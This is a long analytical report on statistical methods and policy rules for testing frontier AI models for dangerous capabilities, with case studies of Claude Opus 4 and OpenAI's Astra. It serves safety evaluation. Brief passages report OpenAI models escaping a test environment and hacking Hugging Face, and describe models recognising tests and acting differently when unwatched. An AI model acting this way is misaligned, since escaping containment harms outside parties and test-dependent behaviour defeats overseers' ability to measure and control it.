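Testers can check results early if the policy sets a total chance of clearing a dangerous model, say 5%, and divides it among a fixed number of planned checks. With three checks, each gets 1.67%. The model then passes if it has no completions in 39 runs at the first check, at most one in 58 at the second, or at most two in 75 at the third. Across all three checks, a model that completes the task in 10% of runs has at most a 5% chance of being cleared.

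If testers plan for three looks at the results, a model with two completions needs 75 runs instead of 61, but testers can stop after 39 runs if the model has no completions.

Equal division is slightly stricter than necessary because the looks share most of their data, so a lucky result at one look tends to carry over to the next. In large samples, five evenly spaced looks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, give a total chance of about 14%. Giving each look 1% would bring the total below 5%, but the statistician Stuart Pocock showed in 1977 that each look can have about 1.6% while the total stays at 5%.

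*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to AI benchmarks. In its data on 206 models that process images and text, testers who accepted a margin of 2.5 percentage points either way could stop early and use 80% less computation. The paper also describes stopping once a score is confidently above or below a preset threshold, which a trigger rule needs. However, its version assumes independent results, a number of looks at the data fixed in advance, and a test statistic that roughly follows a bell curve, which is a bad fit for 2 completions in 30 runs. Its experiments also began with 600 examples and added 100 at a time, and nobody will run the network test that many times.

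### Wald's test on the running example

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, suits small numbers of runs better because testers check the evidence after each one. The policy writers choose an acceptable success rate and a dangerous one, here 2% and 10%. They also choose the error rates, here a 5% chance of restricting a model whose success rate is 2% and a 5% chance of clearing one whose success rate is 10%.

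Testers keep a running total that starts at zero. A completion is five times as likely from a 10% model as from a 2% model (0.10 / 0.02), so each one adds the logarithm of five:

ln(0.10 / 0.02) = +1.609

A clean run, meaning one without a completion, is slightly more likely from the safer model, so it moves the total a little the other way:

ln(0.90 / 0.98) = −0.085

The developer restricts the model if the total reaches ln(0.95 / 0.05), or +2.944, and clears it if the total falls to −2.944. At either limit, the results are at least 19 times as likely under one rate as under the other.

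After 2 completions and 28 clean runs, the total is 2 × 1.609 − 28 × 0.085, or about +0.83. This slightly favours the dangerous rate but is well short of either limit. Clearing the model requires the total to fall by 3.78, which would take 45 more clean runs in a row. The chance of that is about 40% for a model with a 2% completion rate and less than 1% for a model with a 10% rate.

If the model completes another run before then, the test continues. Testers can work out the stopping points before the test starts.

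| Completions so far | Clear the model when total runs reach | Restrict it if the latest completion came by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | – |
| 1 | 55 | – |
| 2 | 75 | 5 |
| 3 | 95 | 25 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 |

Each completion therefore requires the developer to do about 20 extra runs. In the example, a third completion at run 31 would not trigger a restriction, but a fourth by run 45 would.

Under this plan, a model with a real rate of 2% needs about 55 runs on average, and one with a rate of 10% needs about 40. The test wrongly clears a model with the 10% rate about 5% of the time and wrongly restricts one with the 2% rate about 3% of the time, close to the error rates the policy specified.

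Models with completion rates between the two rates are hard to classify. At 5%, completions and clean runs almost cancel out on average, so the running total is slow to reach a decision. The test takes about 80 runs on average and clears the model only about 55% of the time, although the policy counts 5% as safe. The fixed test with 200 runs clears such a model 80% of the time. A policy should therefore cap the number of runs and restrict any model that reaches the cap without a decision, since this can only make a dangerous model less likely to be cleared by luck.

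The two error rates need not be equal. If the policy allowed only a 1% chance of clearing a 10% model, the developer in the example would need 64 further clean runs instead of 45.

### The plan comes before the first run

All these figures hold only if the developer chose the plan before the first run. Suppose that, after seeing 2 completions in 30 runs, it raises the dangerous rate to 20%. The total is then −1.08, and 10 more clean runs would clear the model. Changing that one number, which the developer could no doubt justify, saves 35 runs.

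The order of the results matters too. If both completions had come in the first five runs, Wald's test would have triggered the restriction at once, and the developer would have skipped the other 25 runs. A developer who adopts the test only after counting 2 completions in 30 runs could overlook this.

A confidence sequence leaves the developer freer to choose when to stop. It gives an interval after every run, and the chance that any of these intervals ever misses the real rate is at most 5%. Testers can therefore stop whenever they like, for any reason, and quote the latest interval. One simple version rules out a rate p after k completions in n runs if

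(n + 1) × C(n, k) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The rule compares p with a forecaster who starts out treating all rates as equally likely and learns from each run. It rules out p once the forecaster has made the results at least 20 times as likely as p did. If p is the real rate, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem that Jean Ville proved in 1939.

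Confidence sequences let testers stop at any time, but they give wider intervals and require more runs. For 2 completions in 30 runs, the interval is 0.2% to 30%, compared with 0.8% to 22.1% for the exact two-sided interval. A model with two completions needs 116 runs to clear the 10% line, compared with 75 under Wald's test. Confidence sequences make most sense when nobody can predict how long testing will last, for instance when an outside tester may lose access to the model at any time. The policy still has to fix the trigger line and the scoring in advance.

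### When more runs cannot help

Before doing more runs, the developer can ask what it would do if it knew the model's exact success rate on this test. If it still couldn't decide, more runs won't help. For example, the model's tools might crash in a third of the runs, or the simulated network might contain a flaw that appeared in the model's training data. More runs would then give a more precise success rate on a flawed test, but not a better measure of what the model can do.

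Anthropic's 2025 policy required more than strong test results to clear a model, and more test runs help only with those results. The company also had to show that it had mapped the likely threats and that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version without safety training. Finally, it had to forecast whether more training or better elicitation would raise the scores before the next round of testing.

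The evidence needed depends on the weakness in the test. If testers suspect poor elicitation, they can check their procedure on a reference model. If the model may have memorised the tasks, they need new ones. If the model might recognise the test, they need a more realistic setting or a study of how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. If it is unclear whether a high score means real danger, the developer needs an experiment with people or an assessment by experts who do the work themselves.

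Such evidence can't be added to Wald's running total. The policy can still specify in advance what kind of finding would clear the model and who will judge it, and keep the provisional restrictions in place until that judgment is made.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 even though it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, one of its capability thresholds. Under the policy then in force, a model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model over the threshold needed a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and most other attackers outside governments.

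According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, safety evaluators found that an Anthropic model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, spoke of someone trying to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and said "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". This is a much weaker claim than saying the model could do it. Anthropic's policy still required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, whereas a policy that restricted only proven dangers would have let the company release the model under its ordinary ones.

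The policy also required a company that can't show a model is below one threshold to check whether it is below the next. For these weapons, the next threshold was CBRN-4, which concerned substantial help to state programmes that already have expert teams. Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the ASL-4 safeguards. It therefore treated the model as one that might have crossed the first threshold but not the second, and chose safeguards suited to a model that had crossed the first.

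Obsolete's criticism concerns that second line. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including its warning evaluations, by the time it reached ASL-3. By May 2025, the policy described the ASL-4 capability thresholds in a sentence or two each, but it didn't include those evaluations or a full account of the safeguards. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Companies do need to revise their policies, but the criticism is still valid, because outsiders can't check a claim to have ruled out that a model reached a line if they don't know which result would have counted as reaching it.

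The decision let Anthropic sell the model without waiting for a definite answer. Anthropic could do this because it had the stronger safeguards ready. A company without them would have had to delay the release or find interim measures, so how much an unresolved result disrupts a release depends largely on what the company prepared before the test.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan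 and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI restricted Astra without waiting for more evidence. It paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and added protection for its weights. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

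Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which is a sensible way to keep the tests going. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The monitoring has its own rule for unresolved results. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

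Astra's test results caused only part of the slowdown. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after that incident, and held back its largest planned run until August 28. An outsider can't tell how much OpenAI would have paused because of Astra alone.

OpenAI needed different tests to settle the question. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, but OpenAI worried that those flaws had been in Astra's training data. Repeating the test would not have removed that doubt, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and during the test it also found and used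 two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts also tested the model themselves. Besides the browser exploits, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, but the published examples come from one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine. OpenAI may have had more evidence, and its conclusion is probably right. But it didn't publish how many systems would have been enough, or what result would have cleared the model. The restrictions came promptly, but when to end them remained a matter of judgement.

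Despite the confirmation, OpenAI said the safeguards it had built in the meantime were sufficient and planned to release Astra soon, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Restrictions ordinarily have this drawback, but here OpenAI had at least confirmed a danger to weigh against it.

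An unresolved result is also easy to misreport. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* opened by saying that OpenAI had assessed Astra's capabilities as "critical", three weeks before OpenAI did so. In the article, John Strand, who owns a security firm, welcomed the slowdown but argued that AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves. Nick Mo, who runs another security company, objected that freely available models already have similar abilities, so limits on paying customers make defence harder. His objection would matter a great deal if it held at Astra's level of ability, but he gave no test results.

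### Waiting periods that apply whatever the result

A minimum waiting period gives slow tests time to finish and makes it harder for a developer to cut them short to meet a launch date. Critics have long complained about commercial pressure on testing. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (The Decoder, 2025) cited a *Financial Times* report that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

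miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes the EU Code's estimate that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 before its release, which is roughly the same.

Anthropic announced a different kind of waiting period on November 30, 2026. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The rule applies to internal use, whatever the tests show, and doesn't itself delay a release. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such speed limits among five principles for legislation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports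 that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone and says Anthropic may lengthen its own period.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from one that nobody can control, the rule would delay that model by 84 days in total. The actual delay may be shorter. The Straits Times also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that rate, two weeks without AI help would set the company back by about one week, and it can keep using its older models in the meantime.

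Fourteen days is less inadequate as time for testing. With ten copies of the network, testers could make up to 140 runs, more than Wald's test usually needs. But 14 days includes only ten working days, half the EU Code's minimum. An eight-week trial with novices would not fit into the 14 days that Amodei's company has adopted, though it would fit into the 60 that he wants from legislators.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the problem of verification. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects count. Outsiders also can't see when a training run ends, so they don't know when the 14 days begin. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who could in principle check both the exemptions and the start date, but the public would then depend on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

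One proposed remedy is to start the waiting period when the developer files the checkpoint with an outside auditor. The auditor could record the date and a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The developer could then no longer move the starting date, and the auditor could later confirm that the model in use is the one that was filed. The developer could still quietly use a model before filing it, so the rule would also have to forbid any use beyond testing until the auditor has the checkpoint.

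A restriction with a time limit, unlike one tied to a test, expires even if nobody has learned anything. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an alternative in which a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under this approach. A review has no fixed end date, but a company in a hurry can also complete one within hours.

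A policy can combine the two by keeping the provisional restrictions until both the waiting period has ended and the tests have cleared the model. In the running example, the developer might finish its 45 clean runs in five days but would still wait the full 14. If the model completed another run on the fifth day, the target would rise to 95 runs, and the restrictions would stay in place until the developer reached it, even if that took until day 20.

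## Testing only some models and checkpoints

Suppose the developer's 45 further runs produce no completions, so it clears the model with 2 completions in 75 runs. All 75 runs used the same checkpoint and the same tools. By the time the runs finish, the developer may have trained the model for a few more weeks, made a cheaper version for its free users and helped a bank fine-tune another. Nobody has run the network test on any of these versions.

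Developers test sparsely mainly because of the cost. At $168 a run, 75 runs cost about $12,600. A developer that saved 200 checkpoints during training and tested each one this thoroughly would spend about $2.5 million on a single threat. If each run took a day and ten copies of the network were used at once, the testing would take about four years.

Developers therefore test a few checkpoints and apply the results to the rest. This works only if the untested versions are no more dangerous than the tested ones. The developer should test the version it expects to be the most dangerous, even if few customers will use it, because a good result for that version also covers weaker ones.

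The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* takes a similar approach. Its safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, generally treats all the versions that together create a risk as one model. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. In the example, the developer would have to consider at least the cheap version for free users and its latest checkpoint with the refusals removed.

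### What can make an untested version worse

Further training is the most obvious cause. A developer that trains a cleared model on more programming problems may also make it better at hacking. Testers can give each new checkpoint a short version of the network test, such as 15 runs, and repeat the full test if the checkpoint succeeds in two or more. This check would flag a checkpoint with a true success rate of 20% about 83% of the time, and one that had stayed at 3% only 7% of the time. But it would flag a checkpoint exactly on the 10% line only 45% of the time, so it reliably detects only large increases.

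Fine-tuning can make a model better at a dangerous task even if it makes the model worse at most others. If a security company trains the model on thousands of reports about break-ins, for example, its general scores may fall while its hacking improves. The developer can't test every customer's version in advance, but it can fine-tune a version itself on the most dangerous data its service would accept, and test that. If that version stays below the trigger line, customers' versions probably will too. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss before publishing the weights.

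New tools can make a model more dangerous without any change to its weights. Testers can check the records of failed runs to see which tools might do this. For example, if the model gave up in 20 of its 73 failed runs because it couldn't read a login page, the developer should repeat the test before giving the model a tool for viewing screens.

A model may also do better with more computing power per answer, which lets it reason for longer or try several approaches. Testers can check this by running the same checkpoint at several budgets. Suppose it succeeds in 3% of runs at $168 each, 5% at $700 and 8% at $2,800. The rate is still rising, so the 3% applies only to attackers who spend $168 per run. If the rate had instead levelled off after $700, larger budgets would probably matter little.

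Finally, an ability can appear suddenly, especially if testers count only complete successes. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack in 0.6% of runs. At 90% per step it completes 3.4% of runs, and at 95% it completes 19%. Testers who count only completed attacks would see almost no success until the model was already dangerous. Counting completed steps would reveal the improvement earlier. If the steps themselves become possible all at once, only a test of the new checkpoint will show it.

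Three of these changes that each multiply the success rate by 1.5 would together multiply it by about 3.4, although a developer might consider each one too small to justify a new test.

### When to test again

A developer can schedule new tests in several ways, and each has its own blind spot.

| When the developer retests | What this catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| After a set increase in training compute | Gains from further training | New tools, small amounts of specialised training, more computing per answer |
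| After a set number of months | Gains from any source, eventually | Fast changes between two dates |
| When a cheap general benchmark rises | Broad improvement | A narrow gain in a dangerous skill |
| After any substantial change | New tools and versions, before release | A series of small changes |

Anthropic's earlier policies combined several of these. Besides the fourfold increase in effective compute, they set a calendar limit of three months in 2023 and six months by May 2025. The later version used calendar time to account for better prompts, tools and fine-tuning because Anthropic could not measure their effect precisely. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order full tests at any time.

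Anthropic's current policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first.

The schedule in the current version is for publishing risk reports, which Anthropic must do every three to six months. Each report must cover all its publicly deployed models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than the models already covered, using information at most 30 days old. Anthropic must also separately analyse any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed for these risks. It must analyse an internal model within 30 days of recognising that the model poses significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research. The reports have to include test results, but Anthropic expects to analyse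 similar models together, so one model's results may still stand for another's.

Google's schedule depends on changes to the model. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in effect since April, the company fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. After a round of post-training (the training that follows the main run), staff check various checkpoints for a material increase in capability. They consider the model's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and may add quick versions of the tests for dangerous abilities. Google repeats the full assessment if a later version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the reasons for judging the risk acceptable.

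Google compares each version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, rather than with the previous version. This is a strength because many small gains will eventually count as a large one. But general benchmarks could miss a narrow gain in hacking, and Google's own staff decide which gains are meaningful.

The EU Code allows all of these schedules and adds a calendar limit. Providers must run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute per answer or what the model can use, such as tools, but must describe and justify their choice in their safety framework. These tests can be automated and needn't meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, but their results can lead to a deeper assessment.

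Samwald and colleagues require a full assessment before release and whenever something materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable. Their examples include further training, new tools and more computing per answer. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before customers receive the changed version. The provider must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, though it needn't repeat parts of the assessment that are still appropriate. The six-month update isn't required if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month.

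### How far below the trigger line

A developer that tests every six months has to know whether its model will still be below the trigger line at the end of that period. The growth buffer, the gap between the alert line and the trigger line, allows for the improvement in between. If an ability doubles every d months and tests are t months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) from one test to the next. So

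alert line = trigger line / 2^(t/d)

If the ability doubles every 4 months and tests are 6 months apart, it grows about 2.8-fold (2^1.5) between tests, so the alert line should be about 35% of the trigger line. For the network test, where the trigger line is 10%, the alert line is 3.5%. A model just below 3.5% at one test will be just below 10% at the next.

The right doubling time is uncertain. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) quotes METR's finding that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of close to four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For a 10% trigger line, the alert line would be as follows:

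| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 4 months | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 months | 3.5% | 1.3% |

These doubling times describe task length, and the success rate on one network may grow faster or slower. A developer would do better to run its last few models on the same network and measure the growth there. A success rate can't keep doubling for long, so the formula doesn't suit a trigger line such as 80%.

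The growth buffer is added to the statistical margin. The model in the example scored 2.7% (2 in 75), below the 3.5% alert line, but the exact upper bound for 2 completions in a fixed set of 75 runs is 8.2%. If the real rate were that high and doubled every four months, the model's successors would reach the trigger line in about five weeks. To show that the rate is below 3.5%, the developer would need nearly 180 runs with only two completions. It doesn't have to restrict the model in the meantime, but it should test again well before six months have passed.

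The interval should also include the time needed to act. If full testing takes another month after the alert, the ability has seven months to grow, and the alert line falls to 3.0%. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this kind of delay. Its sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, so training could go 50% past the point where a test was due. The 2025 policy also allowed for improvements that customers might make through Anthropic's fine-tuning service or that thieves might make to a stolen copy. The company acknowledged that such effects are very difficult to estimate.

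Google's alert thresholds have the same purpose. Google may test more often or move the thresholds if progress is faster than expected. It may also update a threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the test turns out to be easier than Google thought. But if Google raises the threshold every time a model reaches it, there is no longer a buffer before the critical level.

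The buffer fails if progress speeds up. Suppose the developer assumes a doubling time of four months, but the real one is two. A model at 3.4% is below the alert line, so it stays on sale. Its updated versions reach 10% after about three months and 27% by the next test, so for nearly three months the developer unknowingly sells a model that is over the 10% limit.

A sudden jump can be worse. On the 32-step network, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time also scores 3.4%. If one update raises this per-step rate to 95%, the score rises to 19%, a 5.6-fold increase when the buffer allowed for only a 2.8-fold one. The developer could choose a larger buffer, but nobody knows how large the next jump will be, and a buffer large enough to make the alert line very low would require hundreds of runs for every model. The 15-run check on each new checkpoint protects better because it would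 flag a 19% model about four times out of five.

### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

Under the EU Code, a provider can do less for a model that closely resembles one it has already assessed. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, the provider needn't give outside researchers free access to study that risk after release. If this is true for every risk the provider has identified, it can also skip the six-month updates. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on wiki.krisyotam.com, this status also exempts a model from testing by independent evaluators. The provider must still do its own assessment before release.

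The comparison requires a safe reference model. This can be a model whose full assessment found the risks acceptable and whose report the AI Office has received, or one that was already on the market when the Code came out. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

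- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant light benchmarks, within a "negligible margin of error". Minor gains are allowed if they don't materially increase the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

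Samwald and colleagues also require a wide safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what the provider knows about the reference model.

These conditions would easily cover a smaller, weaker version for free users. They are harder to apply to a model about as strong as the reference model, because the Code doesn't specify how large a negligible margin is. With ten benchmarks, even an exact copy of the reference model would score higher on at least one of them 99.9% of the time by chance, so whether the copy qualifies depends entirely on the margin. If both models score around 50% on 500 separate questions each, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points. Narrowing that to one point would take about 19,000 questions per model, too many for a light benchmark. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the number needed, by an amount that depends on how often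 they fail on the same ones.

Small gains can also accumulate. A model that is judged similar to its predecessor and completes its own assessment can become the reference for the next one. If each model's success rate on the network test is 5% higher than the last one's, a rate of 6.7% grows to 10.9% in ten steps. Every model closely resembles its reference, but the last one is over the trigger line. The provider's own assessments should detect this, but independent evaluators might not have tested any model since the first. Comparing each new model with the last one that independent evaluators tested, as Google does with its own full assessments, would close this gap.

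The exception for older models is also questionable. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web copy by one of the drafters, dates the final text to July 10, 2025. Claude Opus 4 was already on the market, although Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had reached the company's threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic could argue that its stricter safeguards made the risk acceptable and use Opus 4 as a reference. A new model would then need similarly strong safeguards, because the conditions cover safeguards as well as abilities.

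### Cheap tests that decide who gets expensive ones

Regulators have an even larger version of this problem because they have to consider every developer's models. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models, and the chapter's drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15. However, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Zacherl reproduces a statement in which the drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. The drafters recommended raising the threshold or adding criteria based on capability.

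Vanschoren's study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposes a screen with two tiers. The first would run all general-purpose models through cheap capability benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, such as simulated chats with users. A model that scored below a minimum set by a group of experts and raised no concerns in the quick tests would generally be exempt from further safety testing. The others would go on to costlier tests for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. So would any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever its score. The proposal doesn't represent the Commission's position.

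A model with modest general scores could still be very good at one harmful task. Vanschoren warns in the same study that such a model might help with a cyberattack or even a nuclear attack, and that general scores often don't measure these behaviours. The study also recommends classifying models by both their general capabilities and their harmful tendencies, but regulators can't learn much about the harmful tendencies of models they have exempted from the tests.

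The quick tests reduce this problem for manipulation and loss of control, but the first tier has no equivalent for hacking or biology. A small model trained specifically to break into networks could therefore pass the screen with a low general score. The exception for high-risk fields might catch it, but only if its developer admits what it is for.

Whether a screen is worth the risk depends on the cost of the tests it avoids. Suppose a regulator screens 200 models and gives only the best 40 the full network test. At $12,600 per model, skipping the other 160 saves about $2 million. If a successful ransomware attack does $1 million of damage, missing one model that leads to two extra attacks cancels the saving. But nobody could run an eight-week trial with nearly 900 novices for 160 models. A single cut-off for every safety test is therefore hard to justify, and the screen for cheap tests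 should let through a much larger share of models than the screen for expensive ones.

The regulator could also add the 15-run network check to the first tier. This would cost about $500,000 for 200 models, and the regulator would measure hacking ability directly instead of inferring it from general ability.

The regulator can estimate how many dangerous models the screen misses by fully testing a random sample of the exempted ones. If it tests 20 of the 160 and finds none over the trigger line, it can be 95% confident that at most 20 of the 160 are dangerous. That is a weak bound, but without the sample the regulator would have no estimate.

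## Whether old test results still represent the model in use

Suppose the developer now sells its cleared model for a year with no further training and no new tools. The count of 2 completions in 75 runs was accurate at the time, but it describes the networks and attackers in the test, and real ones may no longer resemble them.

A test is a representative sample only if each kind of case is as common in the test as in real use. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, recall an early handwriting-recognition contest in which the training samples came from census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on the census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'.

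### How a result can mislead about an unchanged model

Users and their tasks change over time. OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also updated its instructions to the models during these periods, so users did not cause all of the variation.

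Attackers adapt to the safeguards. Suppose a filter stops all but 10 of 1,000 attack prompts, so 1% of attacks succeed. Attackers drop the prompts that fail and share the 10 that work. If half of next month's attacks use one of those 10 and the rest are like the original mix, the attack success rate rises to about 50%, although neither the model nor the filter has changed.

Test items can leak into a model's training data. If the model hasn't changed since the test, the leak happened before the test, so the result was wrong from the start. A leaked hacking puzzle can lead to a needless restriction. A leaked list of harmful requests is worse, because the model may learn to refuse those specific requests and look safer than it is.

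Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

### Correcting for a different mix of uses

If only the mix of uses has changed, the developer can correct an old result by reweighting it. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts finds two failures, both in the same small category.

| Category | Test prompts | Failures | Share of test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security scripts | 10 | 2 | 1% | 20% |
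| Everything else | 990 | 0 | 99% | 80% |

The raw failure rate is 0.2%. To estimate the rate in real use, the developer multiplies each category's failure rate by its share of real use and adds the results:

0.20 × 20% + 0.80 × 0% = 4%

The estimate is 20 times the raw rate and much less certain. The exact upper bound for 2 failures in 1,000 prompts is about 0.6%, well below a 10% threshold. After reweighting, the estimate depends almost entirely on the 10 security prompts, and 2 failures in 10 are compatible with a failure rate above 50%. If the developer splits the 5% chance of error equally between the two categories, the upper bound on the overall rate is 11.4%, which is above the threshold.

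Testing another 1,000 prompts in the old proportions would add only 10 security prompts. Matching the test to real use would be better. If 200 of 1,000 prompts were about security scripts and 40 of those failed, the estimate would still be 4%, but the upper bound would fall to about 5.6%.

Reweighting works only if every category has some test cases and the developer knows how common each category is in use. The failure rate within each category must also stay the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the relationship between inputs and right answers can change even when the distribution of inputs doesn't. For example, users might request the same security scripts as last year, but a newly discovered flaw in common software could make one of those scripts dangerous.

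### A bound for any change in use

A more general method does not require failure rates for each category. It uses the total variation distance between two distributions. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) defines this as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of cases. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. For the two categories above, it is 0.19, because security scripts make up 20% of use and 1% of the test.

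All the cases in which the model fails also form a set, so the probability of that set can't differ between test and use by more than the distance. Therefore

real failure rate ≤ test failure rate + total variation distance

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives a short proof that applies to any measure of harm between 0 and 1. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 prompts without a failure, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3%. If the distance between test and use is at most 10%, the failure rate in use is at most about 13%. That bound is above the 10% line, so the developer can't clear the model.

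The network test has less room for error. The exact upper bound for 2 completions in 75 runs is 8.2%, so a distance of more than 1.8% between the test networks and the companies that gangs attack would be enough to raise the bound above the threshold.

The bound is often far too high because it allows for the model failing on every case that has become more common. In the security-script example, the bound is 19.2%, while the reweighted estimate is 4%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* studies inputs that trigger bad behaviour and are rarer in the test than in use. In that setting, the real failure rate exceeds the test rate by the increase in the triggers' share times the difference in failure rate between triggers and other inputs. For the security scripts, that is 19% × 20%, or 3.8 percentage points, which raises the failure rate from 0.2% to 4%.

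The general bound is usually too pessimistic to be useful for ordinary changes in use, but attackers look for exactly the cases in which the model fails. When they shared the 10 prompts that beat the filter, the distance was 49.5% and the success rate rose from 1% to 50.5%, the most the bound allows. A policy can therefore reasonably reweight the test results for ordinary users and use the general bound for attackers.

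A test can miss rare but severe cases even when the distance is tiny. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two other common measures of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, can also be arbitrarily small while the worst scores in use are far higher than those in the test.

### Why the distance is hard to measure

A developer can estimate the distance by sorting test cases and real cases into categories and comparing the shares. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) fixes the categories in advance and adds an allowance for sampling error. With 20 categories and 1,000 real conversations, a standard version of this allowance is about 11 percentage points, even if the developer knows the exact make-up of its own test. An apparent distance of 10% could then be 21%. With 100,000 conversations, the allowance falls to about one point.

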